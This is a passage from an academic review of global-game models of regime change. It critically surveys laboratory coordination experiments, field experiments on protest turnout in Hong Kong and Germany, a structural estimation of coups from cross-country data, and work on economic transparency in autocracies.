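These results count against the fear that publishing information makes crises erratic, but they don't show that multiple equilibria are unimportant. Most of the students were studying business or economics, and they all read the same instructions, so they may have had similar expectations. Groups with different experience did behave differently. When the safe payoff was 20, groups that had already played with a safe payoff of 50 used cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that started at 20. Heinemann and colleagues suggest that these students had seen coordination succeed near the safe payoff and had learned to trust the group. This effect was about twice as large as that of public information.

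### After a failed attack

In the 2007 dynamic model, a failed attack discourages the next one until citizens learn something new. Shurchkov (2012), in *Coordination and learning in dynamic global games*, tested this with a two-stage game. If the status quo survived the first stage, subjects could attack it again, sometimes after receiving new and more precise information.

As the model predicts, subjects were less aggressive after a failed attack and more aggressive when new information followed the failure. Shurchkov's doctoral thesis, *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*, also reports smaller attacks when the status quo was stronger or attacking cost more, which the model predicts too.

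In the first stage, though, subjects attacked more than the theory predicts. They may have enjoyed attacking or expected others to attack, and Shurchkov's data on beliefs favour the second explanation. Subjects expected others to be more aggressive than in equilibrium and acted on that expectation. The optimism in the public sessions of Heinemann and colleagues looks similar.

Shurchkov also tested more directly for multiple equilibria in *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (2016), where an outsider who knows nothing about the status quo makes an announcement before subjects decide. The announcement should have no effect if there is only one equilibrium, but if there are several, subjects may use it to predict which one the others will play. The announcement significantly affected the chance of a successful attack when the model allowed several equilibria. According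 to the thesis, which contains an earlier version of the experiment, it had no significant effect when the equilibrium was unique.

The effect of empty announcements is better evidence on multiple equilibria than the comparison of public and private sessions. Groups that share expectations may settle on similar cutoffs whether or not other outcomes are possible. An empty announcement gives them a reason to change their expectations, and here it had an effect only where, in theory, expectations can decide the outcome.

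### Noisier signals and more cautious people

In the basic revolt game, the precision of private signals has no effect on which regimes fall. Precision does matter when the prize from a successful attack rises with the regime's weakness, as in the game of Heinemann and colleagues. A person with a very noisy signal knows that if her attack succeeds, the regime may well be much weaker than her signal suggested, and the prize larger, while her loss from a failed attack is unchanged. Noisier signals should therefore make people more willing to attack.

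Helland, Iachan and colleagues (2021), in *Information quality and regime change*, found the opposite. They had 160 students in Norway, in groups of ten, play the version of the game with a safe payoff of 20. Each signal was within 10 of the true number in eight groups and within 20 in the other eight. The table compares the average cutoffs in the first round with the predictions.

| Signals within | Predicted cutoff | Observed cutoff | Range across the eight groups |
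|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.4 | 37.1 | 22.8 to 44.8 |
| 20 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 31.8 to 51.5 |

The cutoff was predicted to fall by 3.6 but rose by 5.7. With only eight groups on each side, the evidence for a rise is modest (p = 0.08 in a one-sided test), but the evidence that the difference was not the predicted one is stronger (p = 0.03).

Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found a similar reversal in a two-player game. Each player can stay out and get nothing, or pay 18 to take a risky action that yields a prize θ if it succeeds. If θ is between 0 and 100, the action succeeds only if both players take it, and at 100 or above one player is enough. The prize is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. In the experiment, 202 students at New York University each played fifty rounds with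 the same partner.

The average prize of 50 is well above the cost of 18, so a player who knows only the average has good reason to attack. Players with noisy signals should rely more on the average and use a low cutoff, while players with very precise signals should use a cutoff near 36, the risk-dominant point. Szkup and Trevino estimated cutoffs for the last 25 rounds. In some sessions, they also asked players for their beliefs about the prize and their partner's choice.

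| Standard deviation of the signal's error | Predicted cutoff | Observed | Observed when players also stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (θ known to both) | anything from 18 to 100 | 22.1 | not run |
| 1 | 35.3 | 27.6 | 19.2 |
| 10 | 28.3 | 40.2 | 28.8 |
| 20 | 18.7 | 35.8 | 40.7 |

When both players knew θ, more than three quarters of them used 18, the best possible cutoff for the pair. Players with very precise signals also used cutoffs well below the global-game prediction. Among them, those who did not state beliefs earned an average of 34.5 points per round, compared with the 23.6 they would have earned by playing the equilibrium. With the noisiest signals, players who did not state beliefs earned 29.7, slightly less than the 31.4 they would have earned in equilibrium.

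The sessions with stated beliefs show a smoother pattern, but only 58 people took part, and only eight pairs had the noisiest signals. The statistical tests also treat players as separate observations, although two people who have played together fifty times probably influence each other. Helland and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing group averages. The agreement between two experiments with different games, group sizes and countries is more persuasive than either set of p-values.

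The implications of these results for a government depend on which action is risky. Szkup and Trevino suggest that greater transparency could make banks safer, because a lender who renews a loan relies on other lenders to do the same. In a revolt, protesters rely on others to join them, so clearer private information would help the opposition. A ruler might then deter revolt by making it harder for people to judge the regime's weakness for themselves, even without making the regime look stronger.

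### Optimism or a few steps of reasoning

Szkup and Trevino attribute the reversal to what they call sentiments. Their players estimated the prize well, at least with the two more precise kinds of signal. But they expected more cooperation from their partner than the equilibrium implies when signals were precise, and less when signals were noisy. In the theory, a player whose signal is near the cutoff becomes less sure of her partner's choice as signals become more precise, whereas these players seem to have been more confident that their partner would cooperate when they were more certain about the prize.

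The players with precise signals, whom Szkup and Trevino call "over-optimistic", were optimistic only relative to the equilibrium. Their stated beliefs were close to what their partners actually did, so they were responding sensibly to partners who did not play the equilibrium. This explains why the pattern persists but not why it began.

Helland and colleagues offer a different explanation, level-k thinking, in which people reason only a few steps about each other. A level-1 player holds a crude belief about the others, here that they all attack whatever information they receive. A level-2 player thinks the others are level-1 players, and so on. The theory of global games requires this reasoning to continue without end.

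In their estimates, 22 percent of the players are level 1, 56 percent are level 2 and 22 percent play the equilibrium. A level-1 player attacks when her signal is above about 21 if signals are precise and above about 22 if they are noisy. A level-2 player expects the others to attack at these low signals. Suppose she sees 34, where an attack needs eight of the ten players. If signals are always within 10 of the truth, the others' signals are all between 14 and 54, and most are likely to be high enough for them to attack. If signals may be off by 20, more of the others may have signals too low for them to attack. Her cutoff therefore rises from about 34 to about 43, and the average cutoff in the model rises from 35 to 40, which is close to the observed change.

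The fit depends on generous assumptions. Helland and colleagues assume that people are quite averse to risk, and without that assumption the estimates would put 71 percent of players in the equilibrium group. The estimated model also lets people depart from their type's exact rule in 94 percent of decisions, though they still tend to choose the option that pays more on average, so it can fit many patterns. The model's strength is that Helland and colleagues hold the mix of types and the crude starting belief fixed across the two treatments, so the noise alone produces the reversal.

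Szkup and Trevino considered level-k thinking as an explanation for their own data and rejected it. It could match the cutoffs only if the players' crude starting belief about each other changed with the precision of signals, which is odd because that belief describes the least thoughtful player in the theory. Part of the disagreement may come from how experienced the players are. Helland and colleagues study the first round, and level-k thinking is mainly a theory of how people act in unfamiliar situations. Szkup and Trevino study players who have seen 25 rounds of results and can learn how their partner behaves.

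Kneeland (2016) argues that limited reasoning explains the main findings on attack games with public and with private information, including the use of cutoffs. This would seriously challenge the theory, because global games rely on private noise to select one outcome, and limited reasoning does not need it. A player who best responds to a fixed guess about the others has one best cutoff, and so does a player who best responds to that player. Each level of reasoning therefore gives a single prediction even when everyone sees the same number. Shurchkov's announcement experiment is harder to explain this way, because a rule of thumb about what others do would have to respond to an empty announcement in exactly the situations where the equilibrium theory allows several outcomes.

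### When players have different stakes

In the basic revolt game all citizens face the same cost, but real participants, such as a student and an army officer, risk very different things. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, studied games in which players' payoffs differ. When players are identical, the outcome that global games select matches a high share of actual choices. That outcome is also the best choice for someone who thinks every turnout is equally likely, so games with identical players can't show whether people follow the global-game rule or the equal-likelihood rule. The two rules give different answers when payoffs differ.

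Suppose that in the revolt game attacking costs 0.2 for half the citizens and 0.6 for the other half, and private noise is tiny. In the global-game equilibrium, regimes with strength up to 0.6 fall, and nearly everyone in both groups attacks them, because citizens with high costs expect those with low costs to attack. If each citizen instead assumes that every turnout is equally likely, those with low costs attack regimes with strength up to 0.8, and those with high costs attack only regimes with strength up to 0.4. A regime of strength 0.55 would fall in equilibrium but survive under this assumption, because only half the citizens would attack it.

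Heinemann found that the simple rule predicted individual choices better than the global-game selection, which predicted the wrong direction of response to some changes in payoffs. Simple models of limited reasoning also outperformed the selection. People seem to treat the number of attackers as uncertain without working out how others' stakes affect it.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* cites this study as giving only limited support to global games. The criticism applies less to that paper's model of coups, in which all citizens have the same payoffs, than it would to a model that distinguished officers from civilians.

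### The policy game

There seems to be no direct laboratory test of the 2006 policy game. None of these experiments has a player who knows the regime's strength and can pay to raise the cost of attacking before the others decide.

Existing experiments cover parts of this. In the sessions of Heinemann and colleagues where attacks needed more people, raising the safe payoff from 20 to 50 raised students' cutoffs by about 15 points, with both public and private information. The theory predicts increases of 20 with public information and 24 with private information, so a higher cost of attacking deterred people, but less than predicted. However, the students knew that the experimenters had set the payoff and that it was unrelated to the regime's weakness in any particular decision, so they had no reason to take a higher payoff as a sign of fear.

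Shurchkov's announcements are the closest match to the policy maker's move, because they change what people expect others to do. But the announcer knows nothing about the status quo, so subjects learn nothing about it from the announcements. Still, the experiment suggests that a group can coordinate on an arbitrary cue, which makes it more plausible that citizens could agree on which level of intervention means that the regime will survive.

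A test could tell one participant, acting as policy maker, the true value of Y and let her pay to raise the safe payoff. If the model is right, different groups should settle on different levels of the safe payoff that stop an attack, and increases that fall short of a group's level should have little effect. Very weak and very strong regimes should not intervene. The most useful finding would be a group that learned to ignore the policy maker, since the equilibrium without intervention depends on citizens doing so.

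### From points to prison

Participants in these experiments risked very little. In most of the Frankfurt sessions, a student who gave up a safe payoff of 20 to join a failed attack lost about five euro cents, and the average participant earned between 17 and 22 euros. The experiments can show whether people respond to a change in cost, but not how many would risk prison at a given chance of success. Fear or anger might also make people reason differently about a crowd, and the neutral instructions were designed to keep such feelings out.

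The groups were also small. In coordination experiments from 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil found that pairs could often reach the best outcome, but groups of 14 to 16 never did when everyone had to take part. None of the fifteen-person groups that Heinemann and colleagues studied settled on a cutoff that needed more than twelve people. Szkup and Trevino accept that larger numbers would make coordination harder and ask readers to trust only the direction of their results. At most, the direction may carry over to a city of a million, and even that is uncertain when each person has met only a few of the others.

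The largest difference between the experiments and a real uprising is probably that the participants knew the payoffs. The experimenters announced how many attackers were needed at each level of the regime's weakness, what success would pay and how far a signal could be from the truth, and every participant knew that the others had heard the same. A citizen has to guess all of this, and may doubt whether her neighbours are making the same guesses. The experiments also leave out doubt about whether the new regime would be better. If such doubts make people as cautious as noisy signals did, laboratory groups would be bolder than real crowds.

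Each student in the Frankfurt and Barcelona sessions made 160 decisions and could correct mistakes along the way, while a citizen may have only one serious chance to revolt in her life. First-round behaviour is therefore a better guide to a rare uprising than behaviour in later rounds, but it is also the least regular. In the first round of the Norwegian experiment, average cutoffs ranged from about 23 to 45 across eight groups with equally precise signals.

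Free riding can't arise in any of these games because only those who attack share the prize. An experiment could allow it by paying everyone when an attack succeeds, but in a group of ten or fifteen, one person's choice would still decide the outcome fairly often. Whether people leave protest to others when the crowd is large is better studied in actual marches.

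## Beliefs about turnout in the Hong Kong protests

In the 2010s, opponents of the Chinese government marched through Hong Kong every 1 July, the anniversary of the city's return to Chinese rule in 1997. The date was known in advance, so researchers could ask people how many others they expected to march and later find out who had gone. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) did this for the 2016 march in *Protests as Strategic Games*. In their experiment, students who came to expect higher turnout among their fellow students became less likely to march themselves, whereas the attack game assumes that people are more likely to join when they expect more others to. Shadmehr tries to explain this result with his theory of free riding.

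### Telling students what others planned

A week before the march, the researchers emailed all undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. About one in five answered, and 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong completed all three surveys. The first survey asked students whether they planned to march, and had them guess what share of the other participants planned to march and what share actually would. A guess within two percentage points of the truth earned a HK$10 bonus, a little over one US dollar.

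Seventeen percent of the students planned to march. The day before the march, a random two thirds of the students learned this figure and were reminded of their own guess about it. All the students then guessed again what share would actually go. Two weeks after the march, they reported whether they had gone.

The same figure raises expectations for a student who guessed 5 percent and lowers them for one who guessed 40 percent. An average over all students could therefore hide two opposite effects, so Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately.

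| First guess about others' plans | Told the true figure? | Students | Turnout expected afterwards | Students who marched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | No | 288 | 8.4% | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 12.9% | 8 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 28.3% | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 19.2% | 18 (7.3%) |

Fewer pessimists marched after the information raised their expectations of turnout, and more optimists marched after it lowered theirs. Overall, the researchers estimate that when a student expects the share of other students marching to be one percentage point higher, that student's own chance of marching falls by 0.55 percentage points (standard error 0.18, 95 percent confidence interval about 0.2 to 0.9). They warn against taking the size literally, because the information also affected how many people students expected to march in the city as a whole.

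Only 37 students in the sample marched, so the separate results for pessimists and optimists are fragile. Among the pessimists, the effect is significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the optimists it is larger and clearer, but it depends on a comparison group of 113 students in which only one marched, although about 28 had planned to. They may have stayed home because they expected a crowd, but chance may also have contributed. With three more marchers in that group, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. The combined estimate is more reliable, since it would take a coincidence in both groups to produce it.

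Students might also have lied about marching, but the researchers found little sign that they hid their opinions. They compared students' direct answers to sensitive questions with the results of a "list experiment", in which students report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Students concealed some support for political violence but not their support for independence, which is more radical than joining a legal march. If students had wanted to please the researchers, they would probably have followed the majority, which would have made their actions look like complements.

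### What the guesses measured

Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, argue that the result may have the wrong sign. A student who earns a bonus for a guess close to the truth should report the turnout she thinks most likely, but her decision to march should depend on the average turnout she expects. Suppose she thinks 14 percent is most likely but allows for much larger crowds, so that her average is 27 percent. When she learns that the figure is 17 percent, her guess goes up but her average goes down. If she then stays home because she expects a smaller crowd, a researcher who sees only her guesses would wrongly conclude that expecting a larger crowd put her off.

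In a simulation fitted to the Hong Kong guesses, Canen and Chakraborty find that 34.8 percent of beliefs would move in these opposite directions. The simulation shows that the problem could be large, but not that it occurred. The problem also affects only students who guessed less than 17 percent. In the distributions Canen and Chakraborty use (beta distributions with a single peak), the average always lies between the most likely value and 50 percent. Any student who guessed more than 17 percent therefore also had an average above 17 percent, and the information lowered both. These students are the optimists, who marched more after hearing the figure, so the problem doesn't affect the stronger half of the evidence.

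Canen and Chakraborty also describe a hypothetical optimist for whom the objection holds. She thinks 30 percent is the most likely turnout, but the average of her beliefs is 16.45 percent, so she must also think a very low turnout is quite likely. Some students may have had such beliefs, but it seems unlikely that enough did to reverse the result.

### What the sign contradicts

The attack game assumes that actions are strategic complements. Cantoni and colleagues treat this as the benchmark in recent work on protest, citing the models of Bueno de Mesquita and Edmond. They conclude that models of protest must allow for strategic substitutes, but they don't claim that actions in a protest are always substitutes.

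If protest decisions were strategic substitutes, news would also affect turnout differently. In the earlier example with a public signal, citizens' responses to one another multiplied the effect of bad news about the regime roughly sixfold. If the Hong Kong estimate held for a whole student body, an event that would bring out 100 more students on its own would raise turnout by only about 64, because others would stay home when they expected a larger crowd. Expectations of a large or small turnout would no longer be self-reinforcing, so the attack game would no longer have multiple equilibria.

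The researchers offer three explanations, each with suggestive evidence. The first is free riding. More altruistic students were more likely to march, even among those with similar politics, which fits a march that benefits everyone. The second is that students expected a larger march to provoke a crackdown, as their answers about hypothetical protests show. The third is that going to a small march may prove a person's commitment better than going to a large one. Optimists who marched after learning the figure had friends more strongly opposed to the government than other marchers did.

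Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model offers another explanation, but it fits the evidence less well. In the model, allies who revolt too readily can discourage a citizen from revolting. Moderates should then drop out as expected turnout rises, but the marchers who dropped out seem to have been those with more radical friends. The researchers could not test this explanation directly because they did not ask students whether they thought their own presence could be decisive.

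### A yearly march and an uprising

The 2016 march aimed only to denounce the city's chief executive and rally support for democratic parties before an election, so it was not an attack in the sense of the model. About 26,000 people took part, and nobody expected the government to fall that day. If marchers had cared only about a reward for overthrowing it, none of them would have gone. The researchers surveyed 59 people who joined the following year's march. Of these, 28 said they had believed it would produce political change, and 27 said being politically active was an important part of their identity.

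The march was also one of a series. *Persistent Political Engagement* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that indirectly paid randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. They were more likely to protest a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. In a long movement, a march can succeed by keeping the movement alive, and a person who misses one can go to the next, whereas someone who misses an uprising may not get another chance.

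The Hong Kong government tolerated small and medium-sized marches, so a bigger crowd could make a crackdown more likely. Cantoni and colleagues argue that where every protest is illegal, as in the Soviet Union, a crackdown is practically certain and each additional protester reduces the danger to the others. They therefore think that decisions to protest are more likely to be strategic complements in a single attempt to topple a dictator. The argument is plausible, but their experiment cannot test it.

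The change in expectations was also modest. Pessimists who learned the figure expected about 13,000 more people in the whole city than the roughly 128,000 that other pessimists expected. In the attack game, such a change has almost no effect unless the crowd is close to the size needed for success, so a null result would have been easy to reconcile with the model. A negative effect is harder to reconcile, because a larger expected crowd never makes attacking less attractive in the model. The researchers accept that the sign could change at another level of turnout.

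Students thought larger protests were more likely to bring democracy, but the researchers did not ask them again about the chance of success after giving them the figure. It is therefore unclear whether learning it made students who had been pessimistic about turnout think the march was more likely to achieve anything.

Each student also received the information privately. She had no reason to think that others had revised their expectations, so the figure did not work like the public signals that matter so much in the theory. *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem in a field experiment on support for women's political activism, with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan. It argues that correcting a person's belief in private may not change her behaviour if she thinks that others are still mistaken.

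### Climate strikes, party rallies and canvassing

Some, but not all, experiments in European democracies have also found that people are less likely to protest when they expect more others to. Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021), in *Free-Riding for Future*, adapted the Hong Kong design to the climate strike of 20 September 2019. They surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne and told a random two thirds of them what share of respondents in their city planned or leaned towards taking part, which was between 32 and 37 percent. Eleven percent took part. They estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in expected participation lowered a person's chance of taking part by about two thirds of a percentage point, with a standard error of about 0.2.

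Without the random information, the data would have suggested the opposite, because people who expected more participation were slightly more likely to take part. Enthusiasts may simply expect others to share their enthusiasm. The agreement with the Hong Kong result is useful because the sample was older and more varied, and many more of its members took part. But respondents received no bonus for accurate guesses, so it is unclear whether they reported the most likely turnout or the average. The size of the effect also depends on a statistical model, which predicts that 33 percent of people would join if their expectations fell by 20 points, although the information moved expectations by only about 4 to 6 points.

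Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, studied rallies by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the left-wing counter-protests against them in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. They recruited likely protesters through Facebook and gave each a high or low expert forecast of turnout for both sides. The forecasts were 5,000 or 10,000 in Berlin and 1,000 or 3,000 in Erfurt.

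A high turnout forecast for their own rally reduced the share of AfD supporters who intended to go by 6.1 percentage points, while a high forecast for their own protest raised the share among left-wing supporters by 5.8 points. The forecast for the opposing side had no significant effect on either group. Both groups faced the same large differences between forecasts, so the size of those differences cannot explain why the effects went in opposite directions.

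This evidence is mostly about intentions. The researchers asked people to send a photograph of themselves at the protest, but few did so in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The results from the Berlin photographs are in the same direction as the results for intentions, but only the left-wing result is significant, and only at the 10 percent level.

*Political Activists as Free-Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2022), a study of party campaigning, has better data on behaviour. Before a national election in a Western European country, the researchers surveyed 1,411 supporters of a major party and told half of them that 37 percent of party members planned to canvass door to door. The median guess had been 10 percent. Supporters who learned that their guess was too low planned about one day less of canvassing, compared with an average of four days. According to the party's smartphone app,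 they also knocked on 13 fewer doors, compared with an average of 35, though this estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level. The party had been sending messages that everybody was going door to door, which may have discouraged some volunteers.

Canvassing is a natural setting for free riding. The country's voting system is mostly proportional, so each extra vote adds a little to a party's power and there is no critical number of canvassers. This makes canvassing different from a revolt that fails unless enough people join.

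| Setting | Study | Effect of expecting more people on one's own side | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong march, 2016 | Cantoni and colleagues | Less participation | Reported attendance |
| German climate strike, 2019 | Jarke-Neuert and colleagues | Less participation | Reported attendance |
| AfD rallies, 2018 and 2019 | Hager and colleagues | Less willingness to go | Intentions |
| Counter-protests against the AfD | Hager and colleagues | More willingness to go | Intentions, some photographs |
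| Party canvassing | Hager and colleagues | Less canvassing | Intentions and app records |

### Where complements appear

The left-wing counter-protests are the clearest case of complements in these experiments, but the reason seems to differ from that in the attack game. The Berlin counter-protest included a procession organised by nightclubs, and the one in Erfurt had a free pop concert. Left-wing supporters were more likely to call protests fun, knew more people who had protested, and could expect more approval. In a survey of the German population, 43 percent said they would praise the Berlin counter-protesters, while only 20 percent would praise the AfD protesters. Larger turnout makes a party livelier and public approval more visible, whether or not it makes success more likely. The researchers did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the evidence is only suggestive.

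Social ties also mattered in the canvassing study, where the reduction in effort came from supporters with weak ties to the party, while those with strong ties showed no systematic response. In Hong Kong, the information probably didn't change students' beliefs about their close friends, because they already knew what their friends were doing. People may therefore free ride on strangers' participation but still join when their friends do.

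Observational studies of networks, unlike experiments that change beliefs about a large group, do find that protest decisions are complements, meaning that people are more likely to protest when others do. Felipe González found that Chilean students were more likely to skip school on national protest days in 2011 if others in their network did. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei found that mobile phones increased protest in Africa during economic downturns, in a pattern that fits complements between neighbours. However, as Cantoni and colleagues point out, people can also learn from friends or phones where a protest is and why it matters, so these studies do not isolate the effect of expected turnout.

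There is less evidence on how the perceived chance of winning affects participation. In *Does Party Competition Affect Political Activism?*, Hager, Hermle and colleagues (2020) told randomly chosen party supporters that the main rival party was canvassing exceptionally hard. Later survey evidence suggests that such competition made supporters feel less able to influence politics, which plausibly kept them from campaigning. This fits the attack game's premise that people act when they think they can succeed. But the news was about an opponent's strength, so it is more like a signal about θ than one about the size of the attack.

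## Coups and transparency in cross-country data

The surveys of marchers in Hong Kong and Germany recorded what people expected, but no government was likely to fall on those days. Coup records cover hundreds of attempts to overthrow a government, with known outcomes, but they don't include what the plotters knew. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Matthew Baker, Khaled Eltokhy and Weichao Guo try to infer this from the recorded events. They use structural estimation, which means writing down a theoretical model and searching for the parameter values that make those events most probable. Earlier structural studies of coordination dealt with runs on banks and on short-term debt.

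Their data come from the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a worldwide registry of coups. The data cover 10,764 country-years from 1950 to 2021, of which 463 contain a failed coup and 376 a successful one.

### Benefits, strength and noise

Baker and colleagues treat every country-year as a separate game with two stages. In the first, citizens learn b, the value of a successful coup to those who take part. If b is positive, there is a coup attempt, and citizens play the revolt game with private signals. Otherwise, nothing happens. The "citizens" may be army officers or any other group that could overthrow the regime.

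A participant gets b if the regime falls and loses 1 if it survives, so she joins if she gives success a probability of at least 1/(1 + b). This is the cost c of the basic game. Everyone also believes beforehand that the regime's strength θ is normally distributed with mean z and standard deviation 1, which works like a public signal of precision 1. The regime falls if θ is at or below θ*, where

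Φ⁻¹(θ*) = σ(θ* − z) + √(1 + σ²) · Φ⁻¹(b/(1 + b)).

Three quantities are therefore unknown, and a different feature of the data helps to determine each.

| Quantity | What it governs | Evidence in the data | Variables in the preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit b | Whether there is an attempt | How often attempts occur | Growth, income, age of the regime, democracy score, year |
| Average strength z | Whether an attempt succeeds | How often attempts succeed | Population growth, "coup-proofing" |
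| Private noise σ | How many people join | The size of the attack | Reliability of information, year |

Coup-proofing refers to institutional arrangements meant to reduce the risk of a coup. Baker and colleagues assume that it affects strength but not benefits, which helps them distinguish the two. Their estimates for benefits are much more precise than those for strength, because every country-year provides evidence about benefits but only the 839 with coups provide evidence about strength. Attempts are rarer in countries that are richer, grow faster, are more democratic and have older regimes.

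They first estimate the model with vanishing noise, which requires no data on size. The threshold is then b/(1 + b), or one minus the cost, as in the basic game. If the gain from success is half the loss from failure, regimes with strength up to one third fall. This version reproduces the frequencies of attempts and successes, but it implies that either everybody joins a coup or nobody does, so each of the 463 failed coups would have had no participants.

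### Plots and popular revolts as attack sizes

To estimate the noise, Baker and colleagues need to know how many people joined each coup. No registry has such figures, so they use labels already in the data. They assume that more than 90 percent of potential participants joined coups labeled "popular" and fewer than 10 percent joined those labeled "conspiracy". They place all other coups in between.

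| Assumed size of the attack | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (conspiracy) | 198 | 0 |
| Neither | 254 | 305 |
| Strong (popular) | 11 | 71 |

If σ were tiny, nearly all attacks would be very large or very small, so the many coups in the middle row raise the estimate of σ. Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on mismatches, which are small coups that succeed and large ones that fail. In both cases, citizens misjudged the regime.

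These labels are poor measures of size. The Cline Center (2020) describes conspiracies as thwarted plots and classes them as one of three outcomes, with successful coups and failed attempts. A plot that the police broke up in advance cannot succeed, so the zero in the table follows from the definition. Early discovery also does not show how many officers would have joined. The middle row holds all the remaining cases, including ordinary military coups that went ahead without a popular movement, and the labels do not show that between 10 and 90 percent of potential participants joined them. The success rate is 45 percent with conspiracies included and 59 percent without them.

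### How noisy the signals seem to be

When the model includes no country characteristics, the estimate of σ is 1.02, so a typical private error is as large as the whole range of regime strengths in which coordination matters.

With characteristics included, Baker and colleagues give a typical σ of 1.75, but their coefficients imply lower values of roughly 0.6 in 1950, 0.9 in 1985 and 1.4 in 2021. All four values are below 2.51, the limit for a unique equilibrium when the public signal has precision 1.

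The rise in noise over time is odd, since it means that potential plotters knew less and less about their regimes while television and mobile phones spread. The version without noise instead shows regimes growing steadily stronger over the same decades. When Baker and colleagues allow both trends at once, in a smaller sample, the trend in strength disappears and the trend in noise remains, but it is significant only at the 10 percent level. The evidence that plotters became worse informed, rather than regimes stronger, is therefore weak.

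Fitting the sizes also seems to have made the model worse at fitting outcomes. In the version without characteristics, the average strength is 0.07 and θ* is always above zero, so every coup has at least a 47 percent chance of success, but only 45 percent succeeded in the data.

### Three simulated histories

Baker and colleagues use the estimates to ask how history might have differed. For the 5,076 country-years with complete data, they draw 200 sets of random shocks that would have produced the observed coups and raise one variable by one standard deviation.

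| Variable raised by one standard deviation | Attempts | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual history) | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| Democracy score | 370 | 207 | 163 |
| Coup-proofing | 398 | 198 | 200 |
| Reliability of information | 398 | 225 | 173 |

Baker and colleagues estimate that higher democracy scores reduce the number of coups by about 7 percent. However, their published coefficient suggests that higher scores lower the benefit index by about 0.074, which should remove about 12 percent of attempts. Their margin of 1.2 points on the 7 percent figure covers only the random draws, and uncertainty about the coefficient would allow anything from about 2 to 20 percent. They hold growth, income and everything else fixed, and they do not claim that the effect of democracy is causal.

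In the simulation, more coup-proofing leads to more successful coups because coup-proofing is correlated with weaker regimes in the data. Baker and colleagues plausibly suggest that governments adopt it when they are in danger. In that case, the simulation does not show what would happen if a government adopted more.

More reliable information, in the sense Edmond introduced, reduces σ by about 8 percent. The numbers of attempts and successes hardly change, but the number of large failed coups falls from 3 to about 1.2. Baker and colleagues interpret this as better coordination, because fewer people join attacks that are going to fail.

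Three events are too few to support that conclusion. The link between reliability and noise is significant only at the 10 percent level, and it is not significant in most of the alternative specifications. It is stronger if a large coup is defined by 95 percent participation and close to zero if the threshold is 80 percent. A coup also stops counting as a large failure if participation falls from 91 to 89 percent, though that drop would spare very few people.

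### Results that follow from the assumptions

Neither information nor the regime's strength could have changed the number of attempts in this simulation, because an attempt occurs whenever b is positive. In reality, plotters who know that a regime is strong often don't try, and this restraint appears in the model as a low benefit. The estimates therefore cannot show whether democracies have fewer coups because the rewards are smaller or because success seems less likely. In the raw data, the average reliability of information is slightly higher in country-years with coups than in those without. That difference cannot come from information encouraging attempts in the model.

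The model also cannot reveal multiple equilibria, because Baker and colleagues assume that σ is below the limit and compute θ* with a method that relies on this assumption. They treat an estimate well below the limit as reassuring, but the limit depends on how precise the public's shared belief is, and they set that belief's standard deviation to 1.

They describe this as a normalisation, a harmless choice of units, but strength already has units because θ is the share of people needed to overthrow the regime. If the shared belief had a standard deviation of 0.5, the limit would be 0.63 instead of 2.51. The estimate of σ would change too, and nobody can say in advance whether it would be above or below the new limit.

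Benefits have a similar problem. Baker and colleagues set both the loss from a failed coup and the spread of benefits to 1, although the choice of units can justify only one of these. Coups are rare, so b must usually be well below zero, and only slightly above zero when a coup occurs. In the version without characteristics, the average benefit of an attempted coup is therefore less than half the loss from failure. That may be true, but it isn't based on evidence about rewards.

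The coup model treats each year as a separate game, so it leaves out the calm that can follow a failed attack in the 2007 dynamic model. A country that survived a coup last year differs from other countries only in characteristics such as the regime's age. Researchers could use Angeletos and Pavan's bounds to avoid assuming a single equilibrium, but the predictions would be much vaguer.

### Economic statistics as a public signal

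Baker and colleagues study the quality of private information. *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability* (Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland, 2015) turns to public information and examines whether autocracies that publish more economic data face more protest.

In their model, a leader is either good or bad, and a good one raises everybody's income by g. Each citizen sees her own income, which also depends on luck, and a public statistic about the economy. The statistic has some error, which is smaller when transparency is greater. Citizens then decide whether to protest, and the leader falls if a known share T of them do. Protesting costs κ, and those who take part in a successful protest get a reward β larger than κ.

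In the equilibrium that Hollyer and colleagues study, citizens protest if their incomes are below a cutoff that depends on the public statistic. If the statistic is neither very good nor very bad, enough people protest to remove a bad leader but not a good one. A citizen therefore protests if she believes the probability that the leader is bad is at least κ/β. If the statistic is bad enough, everyone protests, even against a good leader, and if it is good enough, nobody does.

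For example, suppose that half of all leaders are good, g is 1 and luck has a standard deviation of 1. Protesting costs 0.8 and brings a reward of 1, and the protest succeeds if turnout reaches 30 percent.

| Standard deviation of the statistic's error | Bad leader falls | Good leader falls | Any leader falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 59% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 5% | 42% |

Better statistics make bad leaders much more vulnerable but good leaders hardly more vulnerable. The overall risk rises because protest here is unattractive without strong evidence, and precise statistics provide it more often. If protesters had little to lose or few were needed, the overall effect could go either way. Hollyer and colleagues think protest is usually difficult, since successful mass protests are rare.

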